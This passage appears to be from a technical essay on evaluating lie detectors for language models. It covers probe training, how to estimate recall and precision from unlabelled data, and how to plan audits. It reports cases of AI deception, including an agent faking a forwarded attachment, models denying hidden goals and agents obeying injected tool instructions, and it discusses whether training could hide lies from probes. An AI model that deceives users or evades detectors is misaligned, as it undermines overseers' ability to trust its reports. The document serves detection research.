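Whether lies come to resemble honest answers may depend partly on how much control a model has over its activations. Researchers test this control with neurofeedback, in which a model sees scores calculated from its activations and tries to raise or lower them. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) reported that models could shift these scores to some extent after seeing examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights.

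Stricter experiments have weakened that finding. A model might score well without access to its activations by choosing sentences that the earlier scores suggest will do well. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) excluded this possibility by keeping the visible text fixed and hiding the scoring rule. In tests of four open models on three datasets, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) also separates the choice of sentences from changes in how a model processes them, and its title describes the control as limited.

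This is fairly good evidence that current models can't freely adjust their activations during a conversation. It is weaker evidence about training, which changes the weights and can alter activations without any control by the model. FAR.AI, the research group behind both preference-learning studies, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that training is unlikely to hide lies from probes either. It reasons that suppressing internal representations tends to harm a model's abilities, and that ordinary training puts less pressure on activations than on outputs. It also cites its own reinforcement-learning experiments, which showed surprisingly little adaptation to probes, but calls robustness to such pressure an open question.

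The resemblance bound also applies only to a particular set of features, and new features can separate lies that the old ones could not. Suppose tool logs expose half of the company's honest-looking lies. Then β falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the estimated lie rate rises from 2% to 6%, and the limit on recall rises to 60.4%. Adding features can never increase β, because lies that match honest answers on all the features also match them on any subset. If the labelled honest answers are typical, each estimated lie rate is a lower bound, so a clear rise after adding features would show that some lies had looked honest on the old ones.

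It is less certain how much new features help in practice. When Hollinsworth and colleagues retrained their probe on the newly trained model's activations, the rate of undetected deception stayed about the same, so updating the same kind of probe was not enough. Asking the model follow-up questions and applying a detector to its replies might supply different evidence. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that researchers at a February 2026 meeting ranked this among the most informative ways to evaluate detectors, though the ranking reflects their judgement rather than test results.

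A company can also keep a detector out of training and use it only to accept or reject finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) supports this with an example. Suppose 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model, one that behaves as its developers intend, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of the others. If the developers discard every model that fails and try again, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they train against the test and misaligned models can easily learn to pass it, the chance probably stays near 10%.

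The 50% follows from Bayes' rule under the example's assumptions. If only 1% of attempts produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass the test, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Retrying also helps less if the attempts tend to fail together. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* adds that training on a test can improve the models. If training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, a model that passes would have at least a 60% chance of being aligned, even if every model passed, compared with 50% when the test is held back. Cundy and Gleave's results at high recall show that training with a detector can produce mostly honest models.

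As a compromise, Cundy and Gleave recommend using one detector for labelling and keeping another for monitoring. The second detector is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose each detector catches 80% of lies before training, and training leaves only lies that the first one misses. If the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, the second will still catch 80% of the remaining lies. If it misses three-quarters of the lies that the first one misses, it will catch only 25%, even though training never used it.

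## Measuring a detector's accuracy with few or no labels

A company that relies on a detector needs to know how well the detector performs on answers from the company's own model. The company can estimate recall from labelled lies and unlabelled answers. Precision and the false-positive rate also depend on the lie rate, which the company can't determine from these data.

### Recall, precision and the unknown lie rate

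If the labelled lies are typical of all lies (SCAR), the share of held-out labelled lies that the detector flags is an estimate of its recall, *r*. The share of the unlabelled collection that it flags, *f*, needs no labels at all. Flagged lies make up πr of the collection, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{f}, \qquad q = \frac{f - \pi r}{1-\pi},$$

where *q* is the false-positive rate. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive both formulas.

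Suppose the detector flags 3% of the company's answers and 80% of its held-out labelled lies. The last two columns show what happens if the labelled lies were unusually easy and the detector catches only 40% of real ones:

| Lie rate | Precision | False-positive rate | Precision at 40% recall | False-positive rate at 40% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 2.2% | 13% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 53% | 1.4% | 27% | 2.2% |
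| 3.5% | 93% | 0.2% | 47% | 1.7% |

With 80% recall and a 3% flag rate, the lie rate cannot exceed 3%/80% = 3.75%, because any higher rate would mean more flagged lies than flags. Up to that cap, the data are consistent with any precision from 0 to 100%.

If real recall is 40%, every precision halves and the cap doubles to 7.5%. At a 2% lie rate, the company would think it misses 40 of the 200 lies in 10,000 answers when it actually misses 120. It couldn't discover the mistake from what it observes, because the detector still flags 3% of the answers and 80% of the labelled lies. Real recall could be even lower. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a detector caught only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies. With 9% recall, precision at a 2% lie rate would be 6%, and the cap would be 33%.

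Wrong labels have the opposite effect, making measured recall too low. If a tenth of the statements labelled as lies are honest and the lie rate is 2%, Jain and colleagues' correction raises a measured recall of 80% to a true recall of 89%.

AUROC is much less sensitive to the lie rate. Let *A* be the AUROC that the company gets by treating every unlabelled answer as honest. The true value is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{A - \pi/2}{1-\pi}.$$

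If *A* is 0.90, the true AUROC is 0.904 at a 1% lie rate and 0.915 at 3.5%, while precision ranges from 27% to 93% over the same lie rates. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) shows how to turn a range for the share of hidden positives into bounds on the whole performance curve. Claesen and colleagues also warn that precision estimates are of limited use when that share is only roughly known.

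The lie rate can even determine which of two detectors is more accurate. Suppose a second detector catches 60% of the labelled lies and flags 2.4% of the answers. At a 1% lie rate, the PU error formula gives an error of 2.4% for the first detector and 2.2% for the second. At a 2% lie rate, the errors are 1.8% and 2.0%, so the first detector is more accurate. Wang and colleagues prove that ranking detectors by accuracy from PU data requires knowing the lie rate, π, but ranking them by AUROC does not.

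Claesen and colleagues reach a different conclusion about AUROC, giving an example in which two models swap ranks when the assumed share of hidden positives rises from 0 to 10%. The formula above rules this out because it applies the same increasing linear function to both models' AUROCs. The swap therefore probably comes from how their procedure assigns hidden positives within a finite ranking.

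### High AUROC and low recall

A good AUROC does not guarantee good recall at the strict thresholds that rare lies require. Zhang and colleagues tested the AgentDecept probe for false claims on 332 transcripts from Gemini models, of which an AI judge had marked 37 as containing a false claim. The AUROC was 0.979. Recall depended heavily on how many false alarms they allowed:

| False-positive rate per turn | Transcripts with false claims detected |
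|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

These figures are compatible because AUROC equals recall averaged over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. Recall at rates below 2% contributes at most 0.02 to it. A detector that caught no lies at false-positive rates below 5% and every lie at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.95. But on the company's 10,000 answers, 200 of which are lies, a 5% false-positive rate means 490 false alarms.

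A stricter threshold does not necessarily improve precision either. If these rates held for the company's answers, precision would be 28% at the strictest threshold, 37% at the middle one and 29% at the loosest. With only 37 positive transcripts, the order could be due to chance. The 95% interval for recall is about 41% to 71% at the 2% setting and 9% to 34% at the 1% setting.

Zhang and colleagues set the false positive rate per turn but measured recall per transcript, and transcripts in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would put at least one in about 28% of honest transcripts. The AUROC of 0.979 suggests the true figure is lower. If they calculated it over whole transcripts, a detector with 56.8% recall at that threshold can reach 0.979 only if it raises alarms on at most about 5% of honest transcripts. The false alarms would then have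 to be concentrated in a small share of honest transcripts.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines this problem for probes used as alarms. A 5% chance of a false alarm at each opportunity becomes a 40% chance of at least one over ten independent opportunities. None of the paper's four tasks is lie detection, but the pattern is similar. In one task, a probe had to predict whether an agent would follow malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. At the threshold set for 5% false alarms, a version of the probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. The main probe's threshold was set for 10% false alarms but produced 18.7% on the test data.

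Much lie-detection research does not report the figures a company would need. For example, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC as its main measure and leaves strict false-positive limits to future work.

Certifying a threshold normally requires examples of honest answers. Gao calculates that a company needs at least 59 independent examples to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the false-positive rate below 5%. The same formula gives 299 for a 1% limit. When lies are rare, the company can use unlabelled answers instead. If a threshold flags 1% of the collection and a fraction π of the answers are lies, the false-positive rate is at most 1%/(1 − π), or 1.02% when 2% are lies. The company can therefore control false alarms without labels as long as the answers stay the same, but it cannot find out how many lies it misses.

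### Which answers to audit

The company can pay an auditor to label a sample of answers and measure the quantities that the formulas don't determine. The calculations below apply ordinary sampling arithmetic to the detector that flags 3% of answers, with a true recall of 80% and a lie rate of 2%. At first, they assume that the auditor makes no mistakes.

| Answers audited | What the audit measures | Lies found per 1,000 labels |
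|---|---|---|
| Random | lie rate | 20 |
| Flagged | precision | 533 |
| Unflagged | missed lies | 4 |

Labelling a random sample of 1,000 answers estimates the lie rate to within about 0.9 percentage points, which still leaves precision anywhere from 30% to 76%. Labelling just 100 flagged answers measures precision directly, to within about ten percentage points. It also gives a minimum for the lie rate. If the detector flags 3% of answers and 53% of those are lies, the lies it catches make up 1.6% of all answers. Dividing that by recall gives the full lie rate of 2%, but only if the labelled lies used to measure recall are typical of all lies.

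Checking that assumption means looking at unflagged answers. The 300 flagged answers contain 160 lies. If real recall is 80%, the other 9,700 answers contain 40 more, but if it is 40%, they contain 240. A random sample of 500 unflagged answers would turn up about two lies in the first case and twelve in the second, so the company can afford a rough check. A precise one is expensive, as is collecting 50 typical lies for a test set:

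| Lie rate | Random labels to find 50 lies, on average | Random labels for a 95% chance of 50 lies | Unflagged labels to find 50 missed lies, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,500 | 3,100 | 12,000 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 62,000 | 240,000 |

At five minutes per answer, labeling 2,500 answers takes about 210 hours, and labeling 50,000 takes about two years of full-time work. Even with 50 lies, a recall of 80% can be measured only to within about 11 percentage points.

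The company can save some labels by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. Suppose the 700 highest-scoring unflagged answers contain 30 of the 40 missed lies. With 1,000 labels spread evenly over the unflagged answers, the estimated number of missed lies has a standard error of about 19. Using half of the labels on those 700 answers and half on the rest, then weighting each group by its size, reduces the standard error to about 13. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring answers. The company can't skip them, because any kind of lie the detector has never learned would be there.

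An auditor's mistakes matter most when lies are rare. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) built a set of 163,016 transcripts, half of them with falsehoods, and estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong, taking another model's judgement as correct. That is a very good error rate for a balanced dataset. But an auditor who wrongly marked 0.74% of honest answers as lies would measure a lie rate of 2% as 2.7%, and a rate of 0.1% as 0.8%. Among 1,000 unflagged answers, the auditor would find about four real lies and wrongly mark about seven honest answers as lies, so the company would estimate recall at 59% instead of 80%. A second reviewer should therefore check every answer marked as a lie, which takes little work because there are so few.

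### Working with a handful of lies

An audit may produce only a few lies, but there is some evidence that a few are enough to train a probe. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained several kinds of probe on between one and 150 positives. They compared balanced training sets with ones that included many more negatives on two tasks: recognising spam email from the activations of Gemma 2 9B (1,750 negatives), and recognising dishonest MASK answers from those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (340 negatives).

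With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on MASK. With 50 or more positives, the gain in AUROC was close to zero. On text messages, a kind of spam absent from the probes' training data, extra negatives raised AUROC slightly when positives were fewest but lowered recall.

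Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real ones would. Increasing the number of positives tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned the style of the generated text.

This is encouraging for a company with many honest answers and few lies, but the study's negatives were labelled, so it did not test PU learning. Among 1,750 unlabelled answers with a 2% lie rate, about 35 would be lies, far more than the handful with labels. Treating these lies as honest answers might still do little damage, because Tyagi and Heimersheim's linear probes give each class equal total weight, so they would carry only 2% of the honest class's weight. The title's claim of reliability also depends on a balanced, fully labelled test set.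 Without one, the company could not tell which five probes were best.

Testing a probe takes more lies than training one. If a probe flags all five lies that the company held back for testing, its recall could still be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. If it flags 50 out of 50, the lower limit is 94%.

### Who can label a belief

An auditor who labels lies needs evidence of what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence, and each calls for a different labeller:

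| Evidence that the model believes otherwise | Who can supply the label |
|---|---|
| The transcript contains clear evidence against the answer, such as a tool result | any careful reader, human or AI |
| The model answers differently once the pressure to lie is removed | someone who can rerun the model with an edited prompt |
| The model could not have done well in training without learning the fact | the developer, or a researcher who trained the model |

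In one of their tests, two models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them is lying. With the models' reasoning removed, nobody could tell from the transcripts which denials were lies. A probe trained mainly on falsehoods identifiable from the transcript separated the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995. So a detector may catch lies that no reader could label, but the researchers could measure this only because they knew which model had which goal.

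Smith and colleagues describe how such evidence can mislead. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that the facility was secure, but it surrounded the dialogue with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice, as if writing fiction. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. An auditor could reasonably disagree, so the company's measured recall would depend on which rule for labeling lies it had adopted.

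When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a stated plan to mislead the user is strong evidence of a lie. But an audit that relied on such statements would label a lie as honest whenever the model didn't state its plan. It would then count a detector's correct flags on those lies as false alarms and leave the lies the detector missed out of the recall calculation. Questioning the model afterwards can also mislabel lies, because a model that is keeping up a lie may lie again. Auditors who instead train a belief into a model still have to check that the model adopted it.

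An agent's actions are often better evidence of what it believed. One agent in AgentDecept had to forward an email with a return label but could not read the attachment. It created a text file with the attachment's filename, sent that, and told the user it had forwarded the printable label. This is hard to explain as an honest mistake. But Zhang and colleagues' judge assesses whether a report misleads the user, not what the agent believed, so a claim that contradicts the record can count as a falsification even if the agent misread its own results. The probe also used GLM-4.7-Flash's activations rather than Gemini's, so its scores are not direct evidence of what Gemini believed.

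Some answers will remain undecided, and an audit should report how many. In AgentDecept, the judge reached a verdict on 414 of 477 transcripts from GPT-5.6 Sol and found deception in 62 of them, or 15%. Depending on the other 63, the rate over all the transcripts could be from 13% to 26%. If the company's auditor finds 20 lies among 1,000 random answers and cannot decide about another 50, the lie rate in the sample is between 2% and 7%. The detector flags 3% of answers, so if its 80% recall holds for real lies, the lie rate is at most 3% / 0.8 = 3.75%. Leaving sampling error aside, a lie rate of at least 2% then means the detector's precision is at least 53%.
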